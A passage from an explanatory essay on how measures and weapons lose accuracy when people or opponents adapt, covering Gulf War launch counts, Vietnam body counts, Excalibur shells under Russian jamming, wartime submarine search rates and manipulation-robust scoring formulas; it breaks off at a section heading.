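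Once the claimed kills looked doubtful, defenders of the special forces' missions pointed to the launch rate instead, arguing that the hunt had forced launch crews to keep moving and so to fire less often. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) also describes the pace of Iraqi launches as easier to measure than launcher losses.

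The number of missile launches was harder to falsify, because Iraq could disguise a truck as a launcher but could not easily hide a launch from American satellites. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day.

The reason the rate fell is harder to establish. Iraq may have been saving missiles, and launches increased again in the last week. The RAND study on elusive targets notes that special forces searched only western Iraq, from which Iraq fired at Israel. After the first week, Iraq fired at Israel and at the Arab states at about the same rate, which suggests that the ground teams made little difference. The Defense Intelligence Agency found instead that the west's share of launches kept shrinking, which is consistent with the hunt there working. It also compared the launch rate with Iraq's faster rate against Iran in 1988, but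 did not treat the difference as conclusive because Iraq had different aims in the two wars.

The hunt succeeded by a third measure, since Israel stayed out of the war. The RAND study partly credits the visible commitment of elite troops and advanced aircraft, which appears to have persuaded Israel that it did not need to act. That could be true even if the troops and aircraft never destroyed a launcher. But people found this argument persuasive after the first measure had failed, and a planner who wanted to test it would have had to choose this measure before the hunt began.

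### The Vietnam body count

In the Vietnam War, American commanders had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. Their strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and they relied heavily on a count of enemy dead to measure progress.

American units in Vietnam had reasons to inflate their counts of enemy dead. Superiors judged officers partly by these counts, and outsiders could rarely check a figure from a battle in the jungle. A unit could also list dead civilians as enemy fighters. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed American generals who had served there, and most of those who replied thought units had often inflated the figures.

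The enemy also influenced the count by choosing when to fight. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, who led the Pentagon's systems analysis office, told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the enemy started most of the fighting. He argued that the enemy could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week no matter how many troops the Americans sent.

A hypothetical month shows how the two distortions combine. The enemy can replace 8,000 soldiers that month and loses about 400 in each battle. It fights 20 battles and then avoids contact, so it ends the month as strong as it began. If American units report 600 dead after each battle, the reported total is 12,000, and commanders conclude that the enemy has shrunk by 4,000.

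Honest reporting would remove the false 4,000, but the correct figure of 8,000 would still reflect how much the enemy was willing to fight. Sending more American troops might not raise that figure, and a drop might mean only that the enemy was resting.

The enemy did not hold back in the Tet Offensive of early 1968. It attacked cities across South Vietnam and lost a very large number of soldiers. By the body count, this was a great American success. But two months later President Lyndon Johnson cut back the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run for re-election. Haun compares the tank count in Kosovo to the Vietnam body count and considers both inadequate because neither shows whether an army is achieving its objectives.

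### Using AI to judge effects

DeWees (2018) argues in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* for using AI to judge what military actions achieve. DeWees, then an Air Force captain studying for a doctorate in judgement and decision-making, begins with the weaknesses of human judges. When asked what effect an action had, people tend to answer an easier question, such as what effect they or their superiors wanted. They imagine one typical enemy instead of many different ones, and they overestimate his fear and underestimate his anger. They also notice immediate effects nearby but miss those that spread or take weeks to appear.

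DeWees suggests that software could estimate fear and anger from people's writing, faces and voices, over a wide area and for weeks after an attack. Telling the two emotions apart matters because fear may persuade an enemy to stop fighting, whereas anger may persuade them to continue. Software trained to measure fear would apply the same standard even if a general wanted a different result. DeWees acknowledges that the results would depend on the training data, and that commanders might still use them in a biased way.

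Software is a good answer to distortions on one's own side. It would not inflate a body count to protect a career, as an officer might, although it would still need honest data from the soldiers. It could also compare thousands of reports to find pilots who had claimed the same tank.

DeWees does not discuss an enemy who knows about the software and supplies false evidence. Serbian troops smiled for television cameras as they left Kosovo in June 1999. *True Blue* treats this as a show to hide their losses, while other observers thought the units really were in good spirits and ready to fight. Software that read their faces would have reported high morale in either case. Soldiers who expected the enemy to listen to their calls could also fake fear to encourage it to keep using a failing tactic.

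Better recognition of vehicles makes deception more expensive but doesn't end it. Suppose AI improves the sensor in the decoy example so that it reports 90% of real tanks and only 10% of decoys as tanks. Against 100 tanks and 400 decoys, the share of reports that are real rises from 50% to 69%. The enemy can bring it back to 50% by building 500 more decoys. Whether it does depends on the price of decoys and how long they take to build.

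An enemy can also look for weaknesses in the software itself. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made aircraft hard for many computer vision models to recognise. Her remark doesn't show how well the trick worked against any system in use, and developers can retrain a model on pictures of aircraft with tyres. Until they do, a model that fails to detect bombers could miss targets and, after a raid, undercount the surviving aircraft.

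Retraining needs correct examples, which are scarce in war because few strikes are reliably checked on the ground. If developers had trained a model on pilots' reports from Kosovo, Haun's barn would have been labelled a success in the training data, and the model would have learned to treat muddy tracks and yellowish-green smoke as signs of a destroyed tank.

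## How military opponents make tested weapons and tactics stop working

An opponent can change how a weapon performs without interfering with the attacker's count of hits. The count stays accurate, but earlier tests no longer predict it. This happened to Excalibur, an American artillery shell that did very well in trials before Ukraine fired it at an army with powerful jamming equipment.

### What the tests of Excalibur showed

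Excalibur is a 155-millimetre shell that glides to coordinates the crew enters before firing. Motion sensors track its path, and GPS signals correct the errors that build up in that tracking.

The US Army fired the latest version at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in January and February 2014. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, DOT&E, published the results in *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*. Half of the shells landed within 2.0 metres of the aim point. At a range of 32 kilometres, without jamming, the median miss was 3.7 metres, against a required 10. The shell's reliability was 97%, against a required 90%. That figure estimates how often the shell functions properly, not how often it hits a target in battle. A working shell will still miss if an observer reports the wrong coordinates.

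DOT&E found that the shell met its accuracy requirement both with and without GPS jamming. But the summary doesn't describe the jamming, and in any test the testers choose how strong it is and where it comes from. In a war the enemy makes those choices, and it can keep adjusting its equipment until shells start to miss.

GPS is an easy target because the satellites' signals are very weak. Watling and Sylvia (2025) explain in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* that a jammer drowns them out with a stronger signal on the same frequency. A spoofer instead sends a false signal, which makes the receiver calculate the wrong position. A weapon's motion sensors limit the error, but they drift without correction, and false corrections can make them less accurate than no corrections.

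Excalibur's first users faced this problem on a much smaller scale, if at all. One soldier reported that 92% of his shots hit or affected the intended target, according to the U.S. Army's *Picatinny's GPS-guided Excalibur artillery round deemed 'amazingly accurate' by troop*. In Ukraine, by contrast, Russia had about one large electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of the front, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*.

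### How fast the hit rate fell

Published accounts agree that Excalibur shells became far less accurate in Ukraine but differ greatly on how long this took. Daniel Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that the shells' hit rate fell from an initial 70% to 6% after six weeks (Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*). He credited the figures to Jack Watling. But the paper Watling later published with Sylvia gives 70% for the shell's first use in Ukraine and 6% for August 2023, and doesn't mention six weeks.

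The second account comes from confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post and The New York Times reported in May 2024. Researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. Kyiv Post, summarising the newspapers' reports, says the hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August.

One way to compare the two accounts is to assume a steady decline and work out how long the hit rate took to halve:

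halving time = total time / log₂(first rate / last rate).

| Account | Fall in hit rate | Time taken | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | 70% to 6% | 6 weeks | 12 days |
| Ukrainian study | 55% to 6% | About 7 months | 66 days |

The decline in Patt's account is more than five times as fast, which matters to anyone trying to repair a weapon. Ukraine received improved guidance for the JDAM bomb, another American weapon, about three months after first using it. A shell that starts out hitting 70% of the time and loses half its accuracy every 66 days will still hit 27% of the time after three months. If it loses half every 12 days, it will hit less than 1% of the time, and crews will have given up on the shell long before the repair arrives.

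The Ukrainian study is better evidence because it uses recorded shots from a known period. Patt's six-week figure might describe a single stretch of the front after jammers arrived there. An artillery commander in the Donetsk region said his unit had stopped using the shells in early 2023, when the average across the three fronts was still above 50%. The decline may also have been uneven. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine received its first Excaliburs in March 2022 and that they suddenly began to miss a year later.

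Patt also told Congress that a new weapon performs at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Excalibur doesn't fit that timeline well if it worked for a year. The JDAM fits better, since its hit rate dropped within weeks of its introduction in February 2023.

As the hit rate fell, the cost of a successful strike rose from $300,000 in January 2023 to $1.9 million in August, when in the worst case only one shell in 19 hit, according to Kyiv Post. That implies a price of $100,000 per shell. At that price, a 55% hit rate should have cost about $180,000 per hit, so the January figure probably includes other expenses or reflects a lower hit rate. The cost per hit rose at least sixfold, and possibly tenfold.

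Even at 6%, Excalibur may have been at least as accurate as an ordinary shell. According to the Hoover Institution, half of unguided 155-millimetre shells fired at maximum range land more than 250 metres from the target. If the misses are normally distributed in each direction, only about 3% land within 50 metres. But armies pay far more for guided shells to avoid firing dozens of rounds at one target.

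### Whether jamming caused the fall

The Ukrainian assessments attributed the decline to Russian jamming, but they also noted that crews fired far fewer shells later in the study and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Missing observations probably can't explain the whole decline. Suppose observers saw only half of the August shells land, and 6% of those hit. Even if the unseen half had hit as often as in January, the overall rate would be about 30%, still far below January's 55%.

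Mistakes by crews and observers are another possible cause. Excalibur needs time-consuming calculations and programming, and Kyiv Post suggests that crews who skipped steps could have added considerably to the misses. Observers may also have got a target's position or height wrong, and Watling and Sylvia attribute most of the early misses to misreported coordinates. But such mistakes could explain the later decline only if crews had become much worse at a task they were practising.

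Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS. Jamming of GPS receivers inside shells can't explain why those got worse. Russian troops may have hidden their equipment better or used more decoys, and jammers that disrupted Ukrainian drones could have left gunners with less accurate coordinates for every kind of shell. If drone jamming was the cause, electronic warfare would still be responsible, but a better receiver in the shell would not solve the problem.

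The JDAM misses also suggest more than one cause. The US Air Force states that a JDAM without GPS should still land within 30 metres of its target about half the time, if it falls for no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft gives it an accurate starting position. In Ukraine, the bombs missed by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. A lost signal alone does not easily explain the largest misses. False signals could have caused them, or Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets may have given the bombs poor starting data.

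Jamming is still the most likely main cause, because the decline closely followed Russia's use of it and because it affected many GPS weapons. How much of the decline it caused is uncertain, partly because the figures were published without a definition of a hit. The Ukrainian officials who discussed the assessments also wanted Washington to send upgrades, so they had a reason to stress the weapons' weaknesses over their own crews' mistakes.

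### How Ukraine and its suppliers replied

Ukraine stopped firing Excalibur, and by late 2023 the United States had stopped sending it. For other weapons, the two countries looked for ways around the jamming.

In May 2023, the JDAM got improved guidance that resisted jamming better. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The rate was still above 60% for much of the year, The Washington Post reports, so a countermeasure doesn't always make a weapon permanently ineffective.

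Ukraine also attacked the jammers. Crews sent drones against known electronic warfare systems before firing rockets from HIMARS launchers, and this worked in some cases. The United States planned to fit some JDAMs with seekers that home in on a jammer's signal, so operators would have to stop transmitting to stay hidden from these bombs.

Other weapons depended less on GPS. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile also navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Ukraine also asked for old M26 rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and have no guidance system to jam.

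The most successful weapon in the assessments was the GBU-39, a small American bomb that hit its target almost 90% of the time. But Ukraine had received it only in November 2023, and the last assessment dates from April 2024, so Russia had had little time to respond. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that were working at the time to become less effective within a year. Ukraine's ground-launched version of the same bomb did badly, partly because of jamming.

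Software changes are quicker when a weapon's users can make them themselves. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones had a success rate of about 50%, while units that relied on companies for reprogramming struggled to reach 20%. Faster updates may explain the gap, but units with their own programmers may also have had better pilots or more money.

The National Interest's *Dead* describes a test at Yuma in which a laser-guided version of Excalibur, Excalibur S, hit moving targets. Laser guidance can correct the last part of the flight without GPS, but someone has to keep a laser on the target. Hitting moving targets in a test also does not show how the shell would perform under heavy jamming. Little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows how any jamming-resistant Excalibur performs in combat.

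In July, Conflict Intelligence Team (2026) reported a sharp increase in Russian systems for jamming Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use. A Ukrainian adviser had already shown an attack on one of them in June.

### How analysts tracked the search for submarines

During the Second World War, British and American analysts faced a similar contest at sea, and they used a drop in one of their measures to detect what the enemy was doing. German submarines based in France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. They spent much of the crossing on the surface, where British aircraft could find them.

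A simple count of sightings was hard to interpret. It could fall because submarines had become harder to find, or because fewer of them were at sea or fewer aircraft were looking. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, who had worked for the US Navy's wartime research group, describe a measure that separates these explanations:

sweep rate = (sightings × area searched) / (hours flown × submarines in the area).

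The result is the area that one aircraft effectively searches in an hour. The Bay covered 130,000 square miles. If aircraft flew 2,600 hours in a month and made 60 sightings when ten submarines were present, the sweep rate was

(60 × 130,000) / (2,600 × 10) = 300 square miles per hour.

With five submarines and 30 sightings, the figure would still be 300. If there were ten submarines and only 12 sightings, it would fall to 60, and the analysts would know that submarines had become harder to find.

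They could also calculate the search rate of a perfect search. An aircraft flying at 150 knots that sees every submarine within 10 miles on either side covers 3,000 square miles an hour. The actual rate in early 1942 was about a tenth of that. Morse and Kimball attribute a factor of about five to submarines staying submerged by day, when most aircraft flew. They suggest the remaining factor of two may have come from tired lookouts and similar problems.

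In the spring of 1942, a few British squadrons began to search at night with radar and searchlights. The sweep rate rose both at night and by day, because the night attacks drove submarines to surface in daylight. The Germans then fitted their submarines with receivers that detected the aircraft's radar and gave the crew time to dive. By late summer the sweep rate had fallen to about a fifth of its earlier value.

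The sweep rate stayed low for several months, and the British responded with radar on a shorter wavelength that the German receivers could not pick up. They began fitting the new radar at the start of 1943, and by midsummer the sweep rate had recovered. A German air force unit captured one of the new sets in March, but the German navy did not learn of it until September.

Anyone who used the sweep rate from early 1942 to forecast that autumn's sightings would have expected five times too many. That gap made the old rate useful for detecting a change in the submarines' tactics or equipment, because a submarine can't avoid aircraft without reducing the number of sightings. The analysts did need a reasonable estimate of how many submarines were present. If they believed there were 20 when there were ten, they would calculate half the true rate and might suspect a new device that did not exist.

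### What an alarm can and cannot show

A measure also moves by chance, so an analyst has to decide which falls deserve a response. Morse and Kimball give an example in which aircraft flew 520 hours for each sighting in one month, 583 in the next and 667 in the third. These figures rest on only five or six sightings a month, and a statistical test shows that chance could easily have produced the apparent decline in search performance. But if aircraft had made only one sighting in the third month's 4,000 hours, the probability of so few by chance would have been about 1%.

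The same reasoning applies to a shell. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 2024 that troops fighting for their lives will try a new weapon three times and then throw it aside. The table compares that habit with a more patient rule, for a shell that hits 55% of the time normally and 6% of the time under jamming.

| When the crew raises the alarm | False alarm if the shell still works | Alarm if the hit rate has fallen to 6% |
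|---|---|---|
| All of the first three shots miss | 9% | 83% |
| No more than two of the first ten shots hit | 3% | 98% |

The patient rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it uses seven more shells, which are expensive, and it works only if someone sees where all ten land. Both rules depend on knowing how well the shell performed before. Excalibur's test record and early results in Ukraine were no basis for predicting its performance in August 2023, but they clearly showed that a 6% hit rate was abnormal.

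Military opponents can notice that they are losing more often without knowing why. In 1943 the Germans knew from their rising losses that the British had found a new way to detect submarines. They suspected an infrared detector and tried special paints against it. Later they decided that aircraft were homing in on radio waves from the submarines' own warning receivers, and banned the receivers. They did not recognise that the British were using short-wave radar until September, after months of losses.

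The British sweep rate was also ambiguous. It fell to its earlier low again in the autumn of 1943. Morse and Kimball explain this partly by new German receivers for the shorter wavelength, but elsewhere in the book they date the first effective receivers to April 1944. The German navy had already ordered submarines to stay submerged in the Bay as much as possible, and that may account for much of the fall. Submarines that stay submerged travel slowly and see little, so the search was still hampering the enemy even though it produced fewer sightings.

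Responding to a countermeasure before it works can do as much harm as responding late. From December 1943, intelligence reports described another German receiver, called Naxos, that could detect the short-wave radar. Several Allied squadrons switched their radar off completely. Morse and Kimball estimate that the Allies' premature reaction made search aircraft two or three times less effective. Analysts checked whether Naxos was working by comparing radar sightings with sightings by eye. A good warning receiver should have reduced radar sightings much more than visual ones, but in the western Atlantic the ratio between them barely changed until the end of the war.

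Responding early made more sense against the T-5, a German torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. The Allies learned enough from spies and prisoners to build a copy, and found that a noisemaker towed behind the ship would draw the torpedo away. They had finished most of this work before the Germans began using the T-5. The torpedo sank a few destroyers that had not yet received noisemakers, but hit none that towed one as instructed. A destroyer could still do its job while towing a noisemaker, whereas an aircraft without radar lost much of its ability to search.

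A military that stops using a device also stops getting evidence about how well it works. Once Ukrainian crews stopped firing Excalibur, they could no longer tell from its hit rate whether the jamming had weakened or moved elsewhere. Morse and Kimball recommended that aircraft keep using radar even against better receivers, because the receivers would sometimes fail and because submarines would return to the surface if the radar stopped.

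## Designing a measure that survives adaptation

A designer can prepare for adaptation before anyone uses the measure. They can choose a formula that takes gaming into account, or reward only results that people cannot improve without serving the goal. They can also keep people unsure of what will be checked, or make the score matter less. Each approach requires some knowledge of the people involved, and each has drawbacks.

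### Allowing for gaming in the formula

The school that raised its pass mark from 60 to 75 to allow for gaming had to know how much effort faking took. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this effort in their field experiment in Kenya and tested whether a formula based on it worked better with real people.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how each person used their phone. The app imitated lenders' apps, but financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, so the researchers could see how they normally behaved. In other weeks the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received.

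The researchers assumed that a change gets harder the further a person takes it:

cost of a change = ½ × c × (change)²,

where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone who earns p for each extra action will then add p/c actions. The estimates of c, in cents, were 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. A payment of one cent per action would therefore lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, but to make only about two more calls.

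People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so a formula that relies on text messages will partly measure who is good at gaming it. The researchers look for the formula that will predict best after people have responded, which usually means giving less weight to behaviours that are easy to change.

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from a participant's phone use that they had a high income, or some other trait such as a high score on an intelligence test. The researchers assigned participants at random to a standard formula or a robust one that allowed for gaming. The standard formula came from LASSO, a common method that picks out a few informative features. These were the two formulas for income, in cents per action:

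| Behaviour during the week | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

Some participants saw the formula, along with a calculator that showed what they would earn, while others knew only which trait the app was looking for. The researchers then compared what each person received with what they would have received if the app had known the truth. The typical error, across all the traits, was:

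| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust formula reduced the error by a statistically significant 11% among participants who saw the formula, and was about as accurate as the other formula among those who did not. For income alone, the robust formula also did better when participants saw it ($3.48 against $3.68), but this difference could easily be chance.

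This is rare evidence from people who had money at stake and did change their behaviour. But the phone data explained only about 3% of the differences between people in income and intelligence to begin with. Although the robust formula lost less accuracy to gaming, a lender would still need much better data to decide who should get a loan. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose traits for which the two formulas differed substantially, so the advantage might be smaller for a typical trait. Each challenge lasted only a week, which gave participants little time to discover and share better tricks.

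#### What a robust formula costs

A robust formula predicts less well when nobody games it. On data from the weeks with flat payments, its error was $3.74, compared with $3.66 for the standard formula. The gap can be much larger. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, which they designed so that gaming would do great damage, the average squared error was:

| | On data from before the rule | After people responded |
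|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Robust formula | 7.27 | 6.86 |

A company that compared the two on its old records, as companies usually do, would choose the standard formula and be badly wrong.

The designer also has to find out how hard the measure is to game. The Kenyan estimates took months of paid experiments, so the researchers tried a cheaper method and asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses matched the measured difficulty only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. Even so, the model predicted that a formula based on them would capture about four-fifths of the robust formula's advantage for income, though it predicted no advantage for intelligence. Nobody tried the guess-based formulas on participants, but the predictions suggest that a rough idea of what is easy to fake can be worth having.

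Leaving out everything that is easy to fake is a cruder solution. In Kenya, a phone's average battery level was one of the better predictors but also one of the easier to change. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, excluding such behaviours removed useful information and worked less well than the robust formula, which could keep them at a lower weight.

### Rewarding what causes the goal

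A designer may not need to discourage adaptation if the easiest way to raise the score is to do what the designer wants. Podimata distinguishes causal features, which affect a person's real qualifications, from proxies, which do not. Studying more and moving to a weaker school for a higher class rank both make a student look better to a university, but only studying makes her a better candidate.

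*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a rule can get people to choose the useful activity. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's exam score and 2 to her homework score. An hour of looking for leaked exam questions adds 3 points to the exam score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. If only the exam counts, looking for leaks raises her grade more than studying does. If her grade is the average of the two scores, an hour of study raises it by 2 points and an hour of either kind of cheating raises it by 1.5, so she will study even though she could cheat on both.

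If an hour of either kind of cheating adds 5 points, no weighting of the scores will get students to study, because half an hour of each adds 2.5 points to both scores, more than an hour of study does. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version. If people can get the same scores with less effort by doing something else, no rule that rewards higher scores will make them choose the useful activity. Otherwise, a suitable weighted sum of the scores will. When no rule works, the designer has to make cheating harder or measure something else.

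#### Why the designer needs causal knowledge

Suppose half the pupils in a school take notes, and they average 75 on the final test while the others average 55. The school considers giving marks for taking notes, which would lead every pupil to take them. If taking notes caused the higher scores, the average would rise from 65 to 75. But if the pupils who already take notes are more diligent and would have scored 75 without them, the average would stay at 65.

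The school's records look the same in both cases, so it can't learn which is true by analysing the averages. It could ask a random half of the pupils to take notes and compare the results. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) proved in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this difficulty is general. Any method that reliably finds rules that encourage improvement could also be used to identify causes, so designing such a rule is at least as hard as answering a causal question.

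Restricting a measure to causes can also make it less accurate, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) note in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the Kenyan paper. The restriction would have left almost nothing to measure in their experiment, because making more calls or keeping a phone charged may indicate a good income but is unlikely to produce one. The approach suits a teacher, who wants to change what students know, better than a lender, who mainly wants to find out which borrowers will repay.

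The designer still has to observe the cause itself. Study may cause learning, but a tutoring program that rewards hours of study will also count hours when it was open and no one was studying. A test that students take without help is harder to game in this way.

#### When nobody can fake but people still pay too much

In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos modelled banks that set either a medium or a high standard for loans. Good applicants already meet the medium standard but must spend money or effort to meet the high one. Bad applicants can spend a lot of money or effort to improve, or less to fake improvement. Couto and colleagues then considered an ideal case in which no bank accepts a faker.

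Good applicants can still make improvements they didn't need. Suppose every bank has the high standard, every good applicant works to meet it, and every bad applicant tries to fake it and fails. A bank that lowered its standard would accept the same people, so it has nothing to gain from the change. A good applicant who stopped making the extra effort would be refused everywhere. In the model, outcomes that are bad for applicants can become more common as the number of banks falls, though not always steadily. These results are theoretical, but they show that a measure can require too much effort even when it is impossible to fake.

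### Random checks and secret rules

Teachers often cannot test everything they want students to learn. Suppose a course covers two skills and a student has ten hours to prepare. Her score on each skill is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hours help most. If she knows the test will cover only the first skill, she spends all ten hours on it. She would score √10, or about 3.2, on that skill and zero on the other.

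If the teacher will toss a coin to decide which skill to test, her expected score after spending h hours on the first is

½√h + ½√(10 − h).

This is highest when h is 5, so she divides her time equally. She would score about 2.2 on either skill, or 4.5 in total, compared with 3.2 before. Announcing a test on both skills would have the same effect, so the coin is useful mainly because it halves the amount of testing.

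The coin has to be fair, and students have to believe that it is. If past papers suggest a two-in-three chance that the first skill will come up, the student does best by spending eight hours on it and two on the other. Splitting the time evenly also makes sense only if the first hours spent on a skill are the most productive. If a skill takes nearly ten hours to learn at all, she does better by studying only one.

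Choosing test content at random makes marks depend partly on luck. A student who is good at one skill and poor at another will do well or badly depending on which one is tested. Drawing 20 questions from a bank of 200 reduces this problem, because lucky and unlucky questions tend to balance out.

#### Why uncertainty can cost the designer money

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, studied an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Only the worker knows which task he finds easier. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the worker can concentrate on whichever pays best for the effort. In their alternative, the worker learns which task counts for more only after he has done the work. A worker who dislikes risk will then put some effort into both, as insurance.

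Keeping the weights on two tasks uncertain makes a worker balance his effort between them more evenly, but it also makes his pay less certain for the same amount of work, and the employer has to compensate him for that. Ederer and colleagues found that this is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one to the other. If he finds one task far easier, his pay has to be very uncertain before he will do the other. Their result comes from a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how real workers react to pay they can't predict.

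#### Random inspection of refunds

Random checks can also help the shop that pays $10 per refund and $8 per inspection and gets five genuine complaints per 100 orders. If inspecting every claim stops everyone from lying, the shop spends $50 on refunds and $40 on inspections per 100 orders, or $90 in total.

Suppose the shop instead inspects 30% of claims, chosen at random, and closes the account of anyone it catches lying. If an account is worth $30 to a customer, a false claim has an expected gain of 0.7 × $10 = $7 and an expected loss of 0.3 × $30 = $9, so lying now loses the customer $2 on average. The shop spends $50 on genuine refunds and an average of $12 on inspections, or $62 in total. Automatic refunds would cost more than this if two or more in every 100 customers made false claims.

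The penalty is essential because if the shop only refused the claims it found to be false, customers would lose nothing by lying and would still succeed 70% of the time. The shop also has to be confident in its inspections, because closing an honest customer's account is a serious mistake. The penalty deters little if a customer can open a new account in a minute.

#### The trouble with secrecy

The shop could publish its inspection rate, and the teacher could toss the coin in front of the class. They need to hide only the result of the draw, not the rule. Many organisations, however, keep the whole rule secret.

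In Kenya, keeping the formula secret worked well for a week at a time. The standard formula's error was $3.78 when participants didn't know the formula, lower than the robust formula's $4.13 when they did. A designer who cared only about accuracy over that week would have used the standard formula and kept it secret.

Given enough time, people can work out a secret rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a swindler who studied an African lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to create different records. Once he understood what the lender's software rewarded, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The lender may have had little warning, since its formula could have looked sound until then.

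Secrecy is also unfair to people who behave honestly. They cannot prepare sensibly or tell whether a refusal was a mistake, while people with inside contacts can do both. European Union data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. Complete secrecy can harm even the institution that keeps the secret, according to research cited by Couto and colleagues.

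### Lowering the stakes

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that when a designer can only ever measure part of a goal, strongly rewarding that part can do more harm than good. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between tested skills and curiosity, and her pupils' gain in each is the square root of the hours she spends on it. She cares equally about both. The school then offers a bonus for test results. A bonus of 1 is one that matters to her as much as her pupils' gain in tested skills already did.

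| Bonus | Hours on tested skills | Hours on curiosity | Gain in tested skills | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Test results rise with each increase in the bonus, so the school sees only improvement while the total gain falls. This happens even though the test is accurate and the teacher doesn't cheat, because she moves her time to what the school pays for.

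The table assumes that she works ten hours with or without a bonus. If a bonus of 1 also raised her hours to 12, the total gain would be about 4.6 and the bonus would be worthwhile. Holmström and Milgrom's case for fixed pay is therefore strongest when people already work reasonably hard without a bonus, and when effort on one task takes time from another. A school whose teachers do very little may have to accept some distortion to get them to work harder.

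In Frankel and Kartik's model, the designer also does better by putting less weight on the score, but only because students then inflate their scores less. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, weaker incentives help even if the employer has perfectly accurate information about the measured task, because they leave people free to do work that nobody can measure.

Employers can also divide the work. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving some people the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and giving others the tasks that are hard to measure. A tutoring company might pay one group of staff for each error they correct in its exercises and pay the people who design lessons a fixed salary. Dividing the work is difficult when one person has to do both kinds of task, as most teachers do.

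### The case for a fixed public rule

People who know a rule can plan around it. A student who knows that the passing mark is 60 can decide how much to study, and a customer who knows the refund policy can decide whether to risk ordering a vase. If the rule depends on a secret formula or changes often, careful people may prepare for the wrong thing.

A public rule can also help the designer plan, as Lucas suggested for economic policy. The Kenyan results give this some support. The model predicted that switching to the robust formula and publishing it would raise the error by 9.8% compared with a secret formula, and the actual increase was 9.3%. The model was much less accurate for the standard formula. It predicted an error of $7.78 after publication, but the actual error was $4.64.

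People can also challenge a decision more easily when they know the rule. A borrower who learns that a lender refused her because of missed payments can show that someone else with the same name missed them. If the lender says only that her score was too low, she doesn't know what to dispute. Such complaints also help the lender find errors in its data.

A fixed rule limits officials as well. An official who sets the criteria after seeing the applicants can choose ones that favour a friend. If the rule was public before anyone applied, outsiders can check whether the official followed it.

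Officials can still manipulate the results of a public rule if they control the data. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren et al., 2020) cites a study of a Colombian welfare programme. After local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The teachers who graded New York's exams had a similar opportunity. A public rule restrains officials much better if someone else collects the data and an auditor checks a sample.

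Publishing a rule in Kenya made payments less accurate, even with the robust formula. A designer may reasonably accept that loss so that people can understand and challenge decisions. The choice depends partly on how a mistake affects the person concerned, since a bad song recommendation matters little but wrongly refusing a loan or failing a student can affect someone for years.

A designer who keeps a rule public can still use most of the other methods. The robust formula was designed to be public, an exam board can announce that it will draw topics at random, and a school can tell students that practice exercises don't count towards the grade. The designer can also fix a rule for a year and then change it on a date everyone knows, although repeated revision has its own difficulties.

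### Matching the design to the people

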